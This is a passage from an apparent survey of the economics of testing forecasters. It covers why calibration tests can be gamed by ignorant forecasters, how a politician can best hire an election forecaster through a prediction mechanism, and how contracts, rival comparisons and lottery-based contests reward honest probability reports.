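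Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, lets the principal examine the entire infinite record before she decides, and she still cannot screen out an ignorant forecaster. Shmaya's proof covers all "Borel" tests, a mathematical class that includes any test a principal would realistically use, but it requires the forecasts to be about events that will be settled by a definite date. Suppose the forecaster must instead state each day the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days, and he passes only if his forecasts converge on the truth. Shmaya proves that an ignorant forecaster cannot guarantee himself more than a 50% chance of passing this test, but the principal would have to wait forever to learn whether he had passed.

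### Asking for the whole theory

If the forecaster hands over his entire plan, or theory, at the start, the principal can also use his predictions for the distant future and for histories that never happen. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg showed in 2006 that some tests of this kind are not manipulable, but they relied on the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test, called the global category test, without that assumption.

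A simplified version needs only one sequence, the one in which it never rains. The principal uses the forecaster's theory to calculate the chance that it will stay dry through a given day and rain later. This chance shrinks towards zero as the day gets later, so she sets his deadline at the first day for which it is no more than 5%. She fails him if it stays dry through the deadline and rains afterwards.

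If the forecaster's theory gives a 50% chance of rain every day, his deadline is day 5, because the chance of five dry days in a row is about 3%. If his theory gives a 1% chance every day, his deadline is day 299, when the chance of having had no rain first falls below 5%. Whatever his theory is, if it is true, he fails at most 5% of the time.

An ignorant forecaster who draws his theory at random can't be sure of passing. Whatever odds he uses, there is some day before which his theory's deadline will fall with a probability of at least 99%. If it stays dry until that day and rains later, he fails with a probability of at least 99%. The minimax theorem doesn't help him here, because a dry spell can be of any length. Hart mentions a simpler game with the same difficulty, in which two players each choose a whole number and the higher number wins. A player who knows his opponent's odds can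 nearly always win, but no strategy does well against every opponent.

The simplified test can catch the forecaster only after a long dry spell at the start. The global category test applies the same idea to an infinite list of sequences, which includes a match for every possible beginning of the record. It splits the allowance for error among the sequences, so a forecaster with the true theory still passes.

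The forecaster's theory has to include more than a billion forecasts for the first 30 days alone. Many real experts couldn't supply these even in principle, because they learn the chance of an event only shortly before it happens.

Even then, the principal may not catch any ignorant forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni show that an ignorant forecaster fails on a "topologically large" set of sequences, but such a set can have a very small probability. They explicitly don't claim that he is likely to fail, and they don't recommend the test. If he can list a finite number of processes that might be producing the outcomes, he can choose his theories so that he almost certainly passes under every one of them.

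She may also have to wait a very long time. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) proves that under any test that is fair to the truth, a strategic forecaster can avoid being discredited for any number of days fixed in advance, if he may propose any theory. In the simplified test, he could forecast 0.001% every day, which would put his deadline about 820 years away.

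### Ruling out some processes

The principal can do much better if she already knows something about the process. Suppose she knows that the daily chance of rain is never between 10% and 90%. She watches for 100 days and fails the forecaster if the outcome he rated less likely happens on more than 20 of those days. An informed forecaster fails less than one time in a thousand.

Now suppose that a fair coin toss determines whether it rains each day. An ignorant forecaster is wrong half the time on average, and his chance of being wrong on 20 days or fewer is less than one in a billion. That chance is an average over all possible sequences of weather, so there must be some sequences on which he fails the test almost every time. The principal allows for each of those sequences, because weather fixed in advance is a process in which the chance of rain each day is either 0% or 100%.

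The minimax proof fails here because nature can mix allowed processes into a coin toss, which is not allowed. A forecaster who truthfully said 50% every day would fail the test. Olszewski and Sandroni note that their theorem doesn't extend to classes with a gap in the middle like this one. It does extend to the case where the principal knows that the chance always lies between two limits, such as 30% and 60%. A principal who relies on a gap has to be right about it. If rain sometimes really is a coin toss, she will fail honest experts for saying so.

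In *Testable Forecasts* (2021), Luciano Pomatto worked out which classes of processes allow a useful test. Roughly, there must be a random mixture of the allowed processes that is easy to tell apart from each of them. In the example, that mixture is a fair coin, which looks nothing like any allowed process over 100 days. The best tests compare the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual record with its probability under the mixture.

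Without such a gap, even detailed knowledge may not help the principal. Suppose the principal knows that the order of wet and dry days carries no information, so that any two records of the same length with the same number of wet days are equally likely. Such a process is called exchangeable, and De Finetti proved that it is equivalent to picking a coin of unknown bias and tossing it every day. An informed forecaster knows the odds of each possible bias. A mixture of exchangeable processes is also exchangeable, so there is no gap, and *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) shows that every test with a finite record is still manipulable.

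They also construct a test that uses an infinite record and cannot be manipulated. The long-run share of wet days reveals the coin's bias, and the daily forecasts reveal the odds the forecaster gave to each possible bias. If he thought every bias equally likely, he will say 50% on the first day and 67% after one wet day. If he thought the coin was almost certainly close to fair, his forecast will barely change. The principal can then use the construction from the global category test to judge whether a coin with that bias could plausibly have come from those odds.

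It isn't clear that the principal gains much by catching an uninformed forecaster. If he starts by treating every bias as equally likely, he will eventually give nearly the same forecasts as an informed forecaster, just by watching the weather. He may still fail the test. But if the principal allows for every possible process, he can pass any test she runs on his daily forecasts, even though they may never come close to the true probabilities.

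*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Smorodinsky, Sandroni and Weinstein, 2010) restricts the forecaster to theories whose unknown parts an observer can learn from data and then use to predict. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) describes this approach as letting observations accumulate until an informed forecaster can make a sufficiently precise prediction. The forecaster cannot manipulate the test, but it uses more than the forecasts he makes along the way, and the principal has to know beforehand that people can learn the process.

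### Comparing forecasters with one another

An ignorant forecaster is easier to detect when the principal also employs an informed one. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain is 10% or 90%, and only one of two forecasters learns the result. The other says 50% every day. Judged alone, he appears well calibrated, since it rains on about half the days. But when the informed forecaster says 90%, it rains about nine times in ten, so the 50% forecast is clearly wrong on those days. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart build a test on this idea in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), checking each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast that the others make.

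Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), compare how much probability two forecasters gave to what actually happened. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% every day and it rains on 70 days out of 100. A forecaster who always said 70% gave this record about 3,700 times as much probability as one who always said 50%. If one forecaster reports the true probabilities, there is at most a 5% chance that his rival will, by luck, ever have given the record 20 times as much probability.

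The minimax argument doesn't show that an ignorant forecaster can pass a test that compares him with an informed rival. When nature chooses each day's chance at random, the best he can do is report the average. That is enough to pass when he is tested alone, but not to match a rival who knows which chance nature chose.

The comparison works only if one of the forecasters is informed. If neither is, it still produces a winner, and the principal can't tell from the result whether the winner knows anything. For example, a campaign that compares two television pundits and hires the winner may have hired a lucky guesser. The principal may also be unable to distinguish two forecasters who say nearly the same thing, but then it hardly matters which one she hires.

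### Making the strategy hard to compute

*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), by Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra, describes a test that an ignorant forecaster can pass in principle, but only with a strategy that takes an impractical amount of computing to carry out.

Factoring large numbers shows how such a test can work. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Suppose the principal reads wet and dry days as the digits 1 and 0. She fails the forecaster if the first 2,000 digits are the product of two large primes, the next 2,000 are the primes themselves with the smaller one first, and his forecasts gave those last 2,000 digits a combined chance of less than 5%. In all other cases he passes.

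An informed forecaster fails at most 5% of the time, because only one continuation of the first 2,000 days can make him fail, and only if its true chance was below 5%. An ignorant forecaster could pass every time by factoring the number and predicting its factors. Passing on every sequence is no easier than factoring the number, because if his forecasts gave the right digits at least a 5% chance, he could find the factors by drawing digits at random from those forecasts a few dozen times.

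Real weather doesn't encode prime factors, so this test would never catch a real forecaster. It shows that a forecaster with an ordinary computer can't do everything the general theorem guarantees, but it doesn't give the principal a test of election forecasts that the forecaster would find hard to pass.

### Why proper scores are still useful

These theorems apply to tests that must pass an informed forecaster whatever the process is. If every day is a coin toss, an informed forecaster can do no better than say 50%, so a test that must pass him must also pass someone who says 50% out of ignorance. A principal who uses a proper score doesn't have to pass or fail either of them. On coin-toss days, both have a Brier loss of 0.25. When the chance is 10% or 90%, the informed forecaster's expected loss falls to 0.09, while the ignorant forecaster's stays at 0.25. If she pays them by score, the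 informed forecaster earns more exactly when he knows something useful, and honesty is still the best strategy for both. Hedging between neighbouring percentages doesn't help the ignorant forecaster catch up, because it gives him good calibration but not good refinement.

The principal could turn the score into a test by passing anyone whose average loss is below 0.2. An ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but an expert who truthfully reports that the events are close to coin tosses would fail. Olszewski and Sandroni argue that such an expert is worth having, because he can save the principal from wasting time on patterns that aren't there. Their example is the claim that share prices follow a random walk, which economists have tested extensively.

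How much this matters depends on what the forecasts are for. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* points out that the literature on testing doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether a forecaster is informed, whereas in statistical decision theory information is valuable because it improves decisions. A politician deciding whether to run doesn't need proof that the forecaster knows the true probabilities, as long as his forecast leads her to the right decision. But she needs something to compare his score with, such as a rival's forecasts of the same races, because an average loss of 0.15 may reflect either skill or easy questions.

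## Hiring a forecaster on accuracy and consistency

A politician's rule for hiring an election forecaster only has to hire good forecasters more often than bad ones, even if it doesn't catch everyone who knows nothing. Deb and colleagues worked out the best rule for a politician who can't pay for accuracy and has only one election result to judge by. They found that she should reward consistency if she can see the forecaster's information herself, and ignore consistency if she has to rely on his report of that information.

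### The model

Candidates A and B are running in the current election. The voters prefer one of them, and at the start each is equally likely to be the preferred candidate. Nobody observes this preference, which Deb and colleagues call the **state**, but the forecaster receives a signal about it at each of T dates. Each signal is like a private poll that shows either A or B ahead.

A good forecaster's polls show the preferred candidate ahead with probability a_g, and a bad forecaster's with probability a_b, where ½ < a_b < a_g < 1. The polls' errors are independent. The forecaster knows whether he is good or bad, and the politician thinks the two equally likely. At each date he tells her what his latest poll showed, truthfully or not.

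The preferred candidate then wins with probability g, which may be less than 1 because, for example, bad weather on election day can keep one side's supporters at home. After the election, the politician compares the result with the reports and decides whether to hire the forecaster, following a rule she announced at the start. The rule is deterministic, so the same reports and result always lead to the same decision.

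The politician gains 1 if she hires a good forecaster, loses 1 if she hires a bad one, and gets 0 if she hires nobody. Both types of forecaster want the job. Since the types are equally likely, her expected payoff is half the gap between a good forecaster's chance of getting the job and a bad one's. The gap is 0 if each type has the same chance of being hired, and 1 if she always hires good forecasters and never hires bad ones.

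The main example below has three polls. A good forecaster's polls are right 90% of the time and a bad one's 60%. The preferred candidate always wins (g = 1).

### If the politician could see the polls

Suppose first that the forecaster can't lie because the politician sees every poll. All three polls match the winner for 72.9% of good forecasters and 21.6% of bad ones, so a forecaster with that record is probably good. Exactly two match for 24.3% of good forecasters and 43.2% of bad ones, so that record suggests a bad forecaster, even though most of his polls were right. The politician should therefore hire only forecasters whose three polls all match, which gives a gap of 0.513.

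This rule already combines accuracy with consistency, and consistency matters more when the election is a less reliable guide to what voters wanted. With g = 0.8, all three polls point to the loser 14.7% of the time for a good forecaster and 9.4% of the time for a bad one. When this happens to a good forecaster, it is usually because the less popular candidate won. In this example, the politician should hire a forecaster whose three polls all pointed to the loser as long as g is below about 0.89.

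Deb and colleagues first prove that, when polls are visible, the politician's best rule is always to hire a forecaster if enough of his polls match the winner, and perhaps also if enough of them point to the loser. The number required to point to the loser is never lower than the number required to match the winner. With ten polls and g = 0.9, for instance, she should hire him if at least eight polls match the winner or at least nine point to the loser.

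At g = 0.5, the result is unrelated to what voters wanted, so only consistency can help distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. All three polls agree for 73% of good forecasters and 28% of bad ones, a gap of 45 percentage points.

### When the forecaster can lie

If the polls are private, anyone can report three that agree. When g = 0.5, everyone does, and the gap falls from 0.45 to zero.

With g = 1, the politician might still require all three reports to match the winner. A forecaster whose first poll shows A ahead says A and then has to keep saying A, because a single B would lose him the job. He therefore repeats his first signal, much as the estimators in Falk and Zimmermann's experiment repeated their first guess. A good forecaster now gets the job 90% of the time and a bad one 60%, so the gap is 0.30. If the politician takes the reports at face value, she will think that someone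 who passed is 77% likely to be good, when the true figure is 60%.

She would do better to ignore consistency. Deb and colleagues' main result is that the best deterministic rule is a **prediction mechanism**, in which she chooses one date, asks the forecaster then who will win, and hires him if and only if he is right. If she asks at date 3, he names the candidate who led in at least two of his three polls. Good forecasters are right 97.2% of the time and bad ones 64.8%, a gap of 32.4 percentage points.

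The proof depends on a lemma that identifies every deterministic rule under which a good forecaster will report honestly. Under the politician's rule, any complete series of reports gets the forecaster the job whoever wins, only if A wins, only if B wins, or never. Everyone will send a series that gets them the job whoever wins, and nobody will send one that never does, even when it is true. So unless she hires everyone or no one, honest reporting requires each series to amount to a bet on A or B.

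There is a last date on which a report can change the bet, and some series of earlier reports must leave the forecaster able to choose either bet on that date. He can send those earlier reports whatever his polls show, then bet on the candidate he thinks more likely to win. Honest reports must get him the same bet, or he will lie. The politician must therefore use a prediction mechanism, hiring him exactly when the candidate he favoured on that date wins.

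She can't improve on this by asking him whether he is good and using a different rule for each type. A bad forecaster will admit he is bad only if the rule for bad forecasters suits him at least as well as the rule for good ones. She could therefore apply the good forecasters' rule to everyone, and good forecasters would do as well as before while bad ones would do no better.

The lemma also rules out many reasonable-looking rules that don't mention consistency. Suppose she asks for a probability at two dates and hires the forecaster if his average Brier loss is at most 0.2. He gives A an 80% chance at the first date, and then bad polls lower his belief to 30%. If he reports 30%, his average loss will be 0.265 if A wins and 0.365 if B wins, so the pass mark penalises him for changing his mind, whoever wins. No second report can get him hired if B wins, but any report of 40% or more will get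 him hired if A wins. So he reports at least 40%, which he thinks gives him a 30% chance of being hired.

### Choosing the date

In a prediction mechanism, the forecaster does best by giving his honest opinion no matter when he is asked, so the politician only has to choose when to ask. Later predictions are more accurate, but they don't necessarily make it easier to tell the two types apart.

| Date of the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Bad forecaster is right | Gap |
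|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 0.300 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 0.324 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 0.309 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 71.0% | 0.287 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 73.3% | 0.266 |

Each even date does exactly as well as the odd date before it. For example, a fourth poll can reduce a 2–1 lead to a tie but can't reverse it.

A new poll improves the prediction only if the earlier ones were tied. After two polls, 18% of good forecasters and 48% of bad ones have a tie. The third poll raises a tied forecaster's chance of being right from 50% to 90% if he is good and from 50% to 60% if he is bad. It adds 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072 to the good forecaster's overall chance and 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.048 to the bad one's, so the gap between them widens by 0.024. After four polls, only 4.9% of good forecasters are still tied, against 34.6% of bad ones. The fifth poll adds 0.019 for the good and 0.035 for the bad, so the gap narrows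 by 0.015. With enough polls, both types almost always know the answer, and the gap disappears.

The best date depends on how good the two types are. If good forecasters' polls were right 70% of the time and bad ones' 55%, learning would be slower and the best date would be 17. The politician doesn't have to know these figures exactly. In the main example, she loses only 0.015 by asking at date 5 instead of date 3. The best date doesn't depend on g, because a less reliable election multiplies the gap at every date by the same factor, 2g − 1. With g = 0.9, a prediction at date 3 gives a gap of about 0.26.

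She has to ask for each prediction as the polls come in. If she first meets the forecaster after he has seen all five polls, she can't learn what he would have said after three, because his answer will draw on everything he now knows. Deb and colleagues prove that in this case she can do no better than ask for his final prediction.

She could ask for a percentage instead of a name, and hire him if the candidate he puts above 50% wins. But as with the zero-one score, she could then trust only which side of 50% he chose, not the exact number.

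### Keeping to the rule

So far the politician has had to follow the rule she announced. If she didn't have to, and the forecaster honestly reported all three polls, she would want to break the rule whenever exactly two of them matched the winner. Most of his polls would have been right, but the record would suggest that he was bad. Knowing this, he would stop reporting honestly.

Deb and colleagues show that the employer can achieve the same gap without a binding promise. In their equilibrium, the forecaster's reports are random on every date except the chosen one, so she ignores those reports, and he has no reason to make them informative. He is 60% likely to be good after a correct prediction at date 3 and 7% likely after a wrong one, so she wants to hire him only if the prediction is correct.

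This result is encouraging for politicians who can't sign contracts about future hiring, but the equilibrium is fragile because it requires the politician to learn nothing from what the forecaster says on other days. Real forecasters publish throughout the campaign for readers who have no job to offer, and if those forecasts are informative, she will be tempted to use them. He will then start to write them with her in mind. There is also an equilibrium in which all his reports are random and she learns nothing, as there usually is when reports don't directly affect payoffs.

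### How general the result is

Deb and colleagues extend the main theorem from polls that simply show A or B ahead to signals of any kind, whose quality may change over time, and to any number of types of forecaster. The forecaster may be unsure of his own ability and learn about it over time. The state can be anything from a single fact to the whole course of public opinion. As long as the event has two possible results, the best deterministic rule is either to take one prediction at a suitable date or to make the same decision whatever he says. The general model has no simple formula for the best date.

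When good forecasters are scarce, the politician's best choice can easily be to make the same decision whatever the forecaster says. In the main example, if fewer than 40% of forecasters are good, a forecaster who predicts correctly on any date is still more likely to be bad than good, so the politician should hire nobody. If she could see the three polls, she could usefully hire those with three matches as long as at least 23% of forecasters were good. Lying therefore narrows the gap from 0.513 to 0.324 and can also make hiring not worth the risk.

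### Rewarding early calls

The politician can do better than a prediction mechanism if she is willing to hire by lottery. Deb and colleagues found the best such rule for three polls. At date 2, the forecaster can predict the winner or wait for his third poll. He is certain to get the job if he predicts then and is right, but if he waits and is right, he has only a 5/6 chance of getting it in the main example.

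A forecaster whose first two polls agree has nothing to gain by waiting, because the third poll can't change his mind. If they disagree, calling the race at once gives him a 50% chance of the job. By waiting, a bad forecaster gets 60% × 5/6, which is also 50%. A good forecaster gets 90% × 5/6 = 75%, so he prefers to wait.

Under this rule, good forecasters get the job 94.5% of the time and bad ones 60%, a gap of 34.5 percentage points. A bad forecaster would have the same 60% chance if he predicted at date 1, because the lower chance of being hired after a late prediction cancels what he gains from later polls. A good forecaster keeps part of that gain. His first two polls also agree more often, so he is more likely to predict early. The politician is therefore rewarding a sign of consistency, but a forecaster who fakes it by predicting early has to guess.

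The lottery helps here because two matches out of three suggest a bad forecaster. If good forecasters' polls were right 70% of the time and bad ones' 55%, two matches would suggest a good one. With three polls, an ordinary prediction at date 3 would then do as well as seeing the polls, so a lottery couldn't improve on it. But for longer campaigns, Deb and colleagues prove that some lottery beats the best prediction mechanism whenever there are at least two more polls than that mechanism's best date requires. Nobody seems to have found the best lottery for more than three polls.

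A politician may find it hard to commit to a hiring lottery, and others must be able to verify the draw, as Deb and colleagues point out in an earlier version of the paper. With three polls, she can run the lottery without committing to it if bad forecasters with conflicting polls wait the right share of the time, which is 56% in the main example, and guess early otherwise. A correct late call is then equally likely to come from either type, so she is willing to hire only five in six of the forecasters who make one.

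An unrelated event can also replace the lottery. Suppose there is a one-in-eleven chance that a court will annul the election for reasons no forecaster can foresee. The politician promises to hire anyone who named a candidate at date 2 unless the other candidate wins, so these forecasters also get the job if the election is annulled. Those who wait until date 3 get it only if their candidate wins. The gap is 0.322, compared with 0.295 for a prediction at date 3 with the same risk of annulment.

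### More than two candidates

Consistency can matter again when the event has more than two possible results. Deb and colleagues give an example with three results, which we can describe as a race between candidates A, B and C. Each of a good forecaster's three signals names one of the two candidates who will lose. A bad forecaster's signals name the winner half the time and each loser a quarter of the time.

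If the politician takes one prediction at date 3, a good forecaster is right 87.5% of the time and a bad one 56.3%, a gap of 0.313. Suppose she instead makes the forecaster rule out one candidate at date 1 and choose between the other two at date 3. A good forecaster rules out the candidate named by his first signal, who is certain to lose, so he does as well as before. A bad forecaster whose first signal is A will rule out B or C. If he rules out B and both his later signals are B, he will want to choose B but can't. This lowers a bad forecaster's overall chance of being right to 53.1%, and the gap rises to 0.344. Deb and colleagues say this is the best deterministic rule for the example.

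The rule works because a good forecaster never has to take back what he said at date 1. If he learned the same way as the bad one, only faster, he would sometimes want to change his mind too, and the rule would hurt them both. The politician therefore needs to know how good forecasters learn before she decides which statements they can't take back.

With only two candidates, ruling one out is the same as predicting the other, so she can't bind the forecaster to only part of his answer.

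### More than one election

A politician does much better if she can wait for several results. Suppose the forecaster predicts three unrelated elections, with one poll for each, and she hires him only if he gets all three right. His best strategy is to report each poll honestly, because repeating his first answer, which makes it easy to fake matching reports about one election, would not help him predict the others. The gap is 0.513, the same as when she could see three polls about one election. With ten elections and a pass mark of eight, it rises to 0.76.

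Deb and Stewart (2018), in *Optimal adaptive testing*, studied a general problem of this kind. A principal gives a candidate a series of tasks, can choose each one based on earlier results, and then passes or fails him. The candidate knows his ability and can fail tasks on purpose, as a job applicant might pretend not to know a subject to avoid harder questions about it.

They assume that one task is more informative than the rest, so success on it is stronger evidence that a candidate is good, and failure is stronger evidence that a candidate is bad. If no bad candidate is better at any task than any good candidate, the principal should set the most informative task every time and pass anyone who succeeds often enough. Candidates then have no reason to fail on purpose. The order of successes doesn't matter, so a forecaster who gets eight elections out of ten right should pass whether his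 two mistakes come together or far apart. A bonus for unbroken success would only make the principal's decision worse.

The result can fail when candidates are specialists. In one example, one kind of good candidate succeeds at the more informative task 50% of the time and another kind 20% of the time, while bad candidates succeed 40% of the time. Given how common each kind is, failure is slightly better evidence of a good candidate than success. But the principal can't reward failure, because everyone would then fail on purpose. She has to use a less informative task on which success is better evidence of a good candidate than failure. For the same reason, the politician can't hire forecasters for being consistently wrong once they choose their own reports.

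Elections held on the same day are often affected by the same surprises, so ten of their results are weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than ten independent results. If one late scandal moves every race, a good forecaster can miss most of them.

### Obvious winners

Deb and colleagues' basic model starts with two equally likely candidates. In *Screening Knowledge*, Dasgupta (2023) asks what the principal should do when one answer is more obvious. The agent has a belief about a single true-or-false question, and the principal sets his probability of passing for each combination of his answer and the truth. She questions him only once, so she cannot reward consistency.

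The best test needs at most three possible answers: "true", "false" and sometimes "uncertain". An agent who answers "uncertain" may get an intermediate chance of passing. This option is useful because people with extreme beliefs reveal much more about their ability, by being clearly right or clearly wrong, than people with moderate beliefs. The principal therefore wants the truth to have a large effect on the chances of agents with extreme beliefs and little effect on those of agents with moderate beliefs, and a separate answer for the uncertain lets her partly achieve both.

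When one answer is obvious, the principal may have to give less than full credit for it even when it is right. Suppose a candidate is so far ahead that nearly every forecaster, good or bad, thinks she will win. Asking who will win would hardly separate the good forecasters from the bad. If the politician instead hires half of those who correctly predict the favourite and all of those who correctly predict the underdog, a forecaster will choose the favourite only if he gives her more than a two-thirds chance. The answers then distinguish forecasters who are confident in the favourite from those who merely think her more likely to win, but the politician turns away half of the confident forecasters who were right. Dasgupta shows that a principal who can choose the question should avoid this problem by picking one without an obvious answer and passing those who get it right.

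### Forecasters who can show their evidence

In all these models, the forecaster can claim to have seen anything. But a pollster can sometimes show his polls, and the politician may be able to check that they are real. In *Screening Knowledge with Verifiable Evidence*, Dasgupta and Xia study an agent who can hide evidence but can't invent it. The principal prefers agents with accurate beliefs and plenty of evidence for them.

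In the main version of the model, the best test requires a forecaster to predict correctly and to show at least a minimum amount of evidence for his prediction. Suppose the minimum is five polls and A wins. A forecaster who predicted A and shows six polls for A and five for B gets the job. One who also predicted A but shows four polls for A and none for B doesn't, even though his evidence is consistent.

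The politician gains nothing by penalising the first forecaster for his five contrary polls, because the forecaster would leave them out. But the politician can require a minimum number of supporting polls, since a forecaster with too few can do nothing about it. He can therefore use the amount of evidence in the hiring decision again, but not its consistency.

The best test changes again if the principal values evidence so much that she wants some agents whether or not their predictions are right. She passes anyone who shows a great deal of evidence, even if his prediction is wrong, and fails anyone who shows very little, even if it is right. She decides the cases in between by whether the prediction is right. A 2025 summary of the paper by Dasgupta and Xia presents this as the main result, and bases the decision on the total amount of evidence. A pollster who called the election wrongly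 could still get the job, as he could when the politician saw every poll, but now because he did a lot of polling rather than because his polls agreed.

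## Payments, prizes and random checks that resist gaming

The forecasters in the last section had nothing to lose by applying for the job. To try to deter uninformed forecasters, a principal could instead offer a contract on which they should expect to lose money.

### Contracts that an ignorant forecaster refuses

Suppose she pays a fixed fee and deducts $1,000 times the forecaster's Brier loss. A forecaster who knows that a race is even expects a deduction of $250, so the fee must be at least $250 if she wants informed forecasters to accept the contract no matter what they know. But then an ignorant forecaster can accept it too and say 50%. His deduction will be $250 whoever wins, so he can't lose money. Olszewski and Sandroni (2007) prove in *Contracts and uncertainty* that other contracts have the same weakness. If the informed forecaster accepts, so does the ignorant one, by the same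 minimax argument that showed the tests could be gamed.

Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, reply that the principal doesn't need to attract every informed forecaster. If she already thinks the race is even, someone who knows that it is even can't improve her decision. Suppose the true chance is either 20% or 80%, and she thinks the two equally likely. She can then set the fee at $200. An informed forecaster expects deductions of $160, and so a gain of $40. An uninformed one who says 50% loses $50 for certain, and if he picks 20% or 80% by tossing a coin, he expects to lose $140. The contract works because the average of the possible chances, 50%, is not one of them. As with the tests that rely on such a gap, she has to be right about which chances are possible.

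Whitmeyer and Zhang drop the assumption that an expert already knows the answer. Their expert may start with the same beliefs as anyone else but knows how to find out more. In an example based on theirs, the candidate's chance of winning is either 25% or 75%, and the expert can commission a $100 poll that identifies the right figure three times in four. The principal pays the expert $860, asks him to name the candidate less likely to win, and charges him $2,000 if that candidate wins.

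An ignorant forecaster who thinks the race is even expects to pay $1,000 in penalties. He would lose $140 on average, so he refuses. An expert who also thinks the race is even can accept, commission the poll and name the candidate the poll makes less likely to win. That candidate wins 37.5% of the time, so the expert expects to pay $750 in penalties and $100 for the poll, and comes out $10 ahead on average.

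The contract doesn't deter ignorant forecasters who think they know something. Anyone who gives one candidate less than a 43% chance expects to make money, even if he has no evidence for that opinion. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every ignorant forecaster. An ignorant person could hold any belief that an expert might reach after doing his research, so a contract that was a bad deal at all of those beliefs would be a bad deal for the expert too.

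The principal also has to know roughly what research costs and how much it helps. The poll lowers the chance of the penalty by 12.5 percentage points, so with a $2,000 penalty it is worth $250 to the expert. If the poll cost $300, the expert would buy it only if the penalty were above $2,400. If the principal can't put an upper limit on the cost, she can't be sure that any penalty is large enough.

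The argument also depends on the expert not minding risk, but here he could lose $1,240 for an average gain of $10. Raising the fee to $990 would give him $140 on average, but then only ignorant forecasters whose estimates are within half a percentage point of 50% would refuse.

### Using a rival, or making ignorance harmless

A principal with two forecasters can make each one's pay depend on the other's forecast. In *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016), each forecaster receives his rival's Brier loss minus his own, plus a small bonus. Suppose again that the chance is 20% or 80%, the bonus is $50, and the principal pays $1,000 times the difference in losses. An informed forecaster expects at least $50, because nobody can expect a lower loss than someone who reports the true chance. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% against an informed rival expects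 to lose $90 on the comparison, or $40 after the bonus.

Barreras and Riascos's proof sets the bonus at half the squared distance between the two plausible forecasts, which is $180 here. With that bonus, the ignorant forecaster would accept the contract and expect to gain $90. The contract deters him only if the bonus is less than a quarter of the squared distance.

He must also fear that his rival is informed. Barreras and Riascos assume that he judges a contract by its worst case. If he instead thinks his rival has an even chance of being ignorant and also saying 50%, he expects to lose only $45 on the comparison, so the contract is worth accepting for the $50 bonus. Two ignorant forecasters who agree to say the same thing will each collect the bonus every time.

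The method can also separate two informed forecasters when one is more precise than the other. Suppose one knows the chance to within 10 points and the other to within 20. With a bonus of $20, the first can guarantee an expected gain of at least $10 by reporting the middle of his range. The second can't rule out an expected loss of $20. But to set the bonus, the principal has to know how precise each forecaster is.

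Sandroni (2014), in *At Least Do No Harm*, lets ignorant forecasters accept the contract but tries to stop them from doing damage. The aim is for informed forecasters to be honest and for ignorant ones to repeat the principal's own opinion. Suppose the principal thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening. The forecaster's chance of winning a prize starts at 50%. It rises by half the amount by which his Brier loss is lower than hers, or falls by half the amount by which it is higher. If he repeats her 30%, his chance of the prize stays at exactly 50%. If he says anything else and 30% was right, his chance is lower on average. A cautious forecaster who knows nothing therefore says 30%, while an informed one reports what he knows because the payment is a proper score. An ignorant forecaster who likes to gamble, or who wrongly trusts his hunches, can still mislead her.

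A decision maker who makes decisions repeatedly can also limit the damage by dismissing the forecaster. Under the contracts in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, the forecaster may choose how many periods must pass before she can dismiss him. After that, she dismisses him for good once her average payoff, after subtracting what she pays him, falls too low. If he is ignorant, she does only slightly worse than she would have without a forecaster.

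### Why a single prize rewards extreme reports

Few forecasters work under contracts like these. Many compete for prizes, and a single prize can make the most accurate forecaster lose.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 50% chance. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob has the best score if the event happens, and Charlie has the best score if it doesn't, so Alice cannot win even though she is right about the chance. If she says 0% or 100% instead, she wins half the time.

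In contests with more questions, luck matters less and forecasters gain less by exaggerating, but short contests are common. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the true distribution behind every question and competed against 30 rivals who did not. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest and 17.3% when she misstated her uncertainty on two of the questions.

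Contestants also spend time predicting what their rivals will do when they could be working on the questions. The contestant mentioned at the start, who searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, won the 2017 college basketball contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit.

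### Drawing the winner by lottery

The same paper proves that a contest needs a random element to make honesty strictly the best strategy. Its solution for a single event is the **event lottery** (ELF), which works as follows.

1. Each of the n forecasters reports a probability.
2. When the result is known, each gets a score of 1 minus his Brier loss.
3. Each starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser adds 1/n times the difference between his score and the average score of the others.
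4. The organiser draws the winner using these chances.

The chances always add up to 100%, because whatever one forecaster gains the others lose. None is negative, because the scores stay between 0 and 1.

| Forecaster | Report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 50% | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Bob | 90% | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie | 10% | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

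Alice is now the favourite. If she said 100%, her average chance would fall to 30.3%. Her report affects her chance only through her own score, which is proper, so honesty gives her the best chance whatever she thinks of Bob and Charlie. Risk aversion doesn't change this, because she either wins the prize or doesn't. Dividing each score by the total would also make the chances add up to 100%, but the total depends on the result, so this would reward misreporting in the same way as a skill score.

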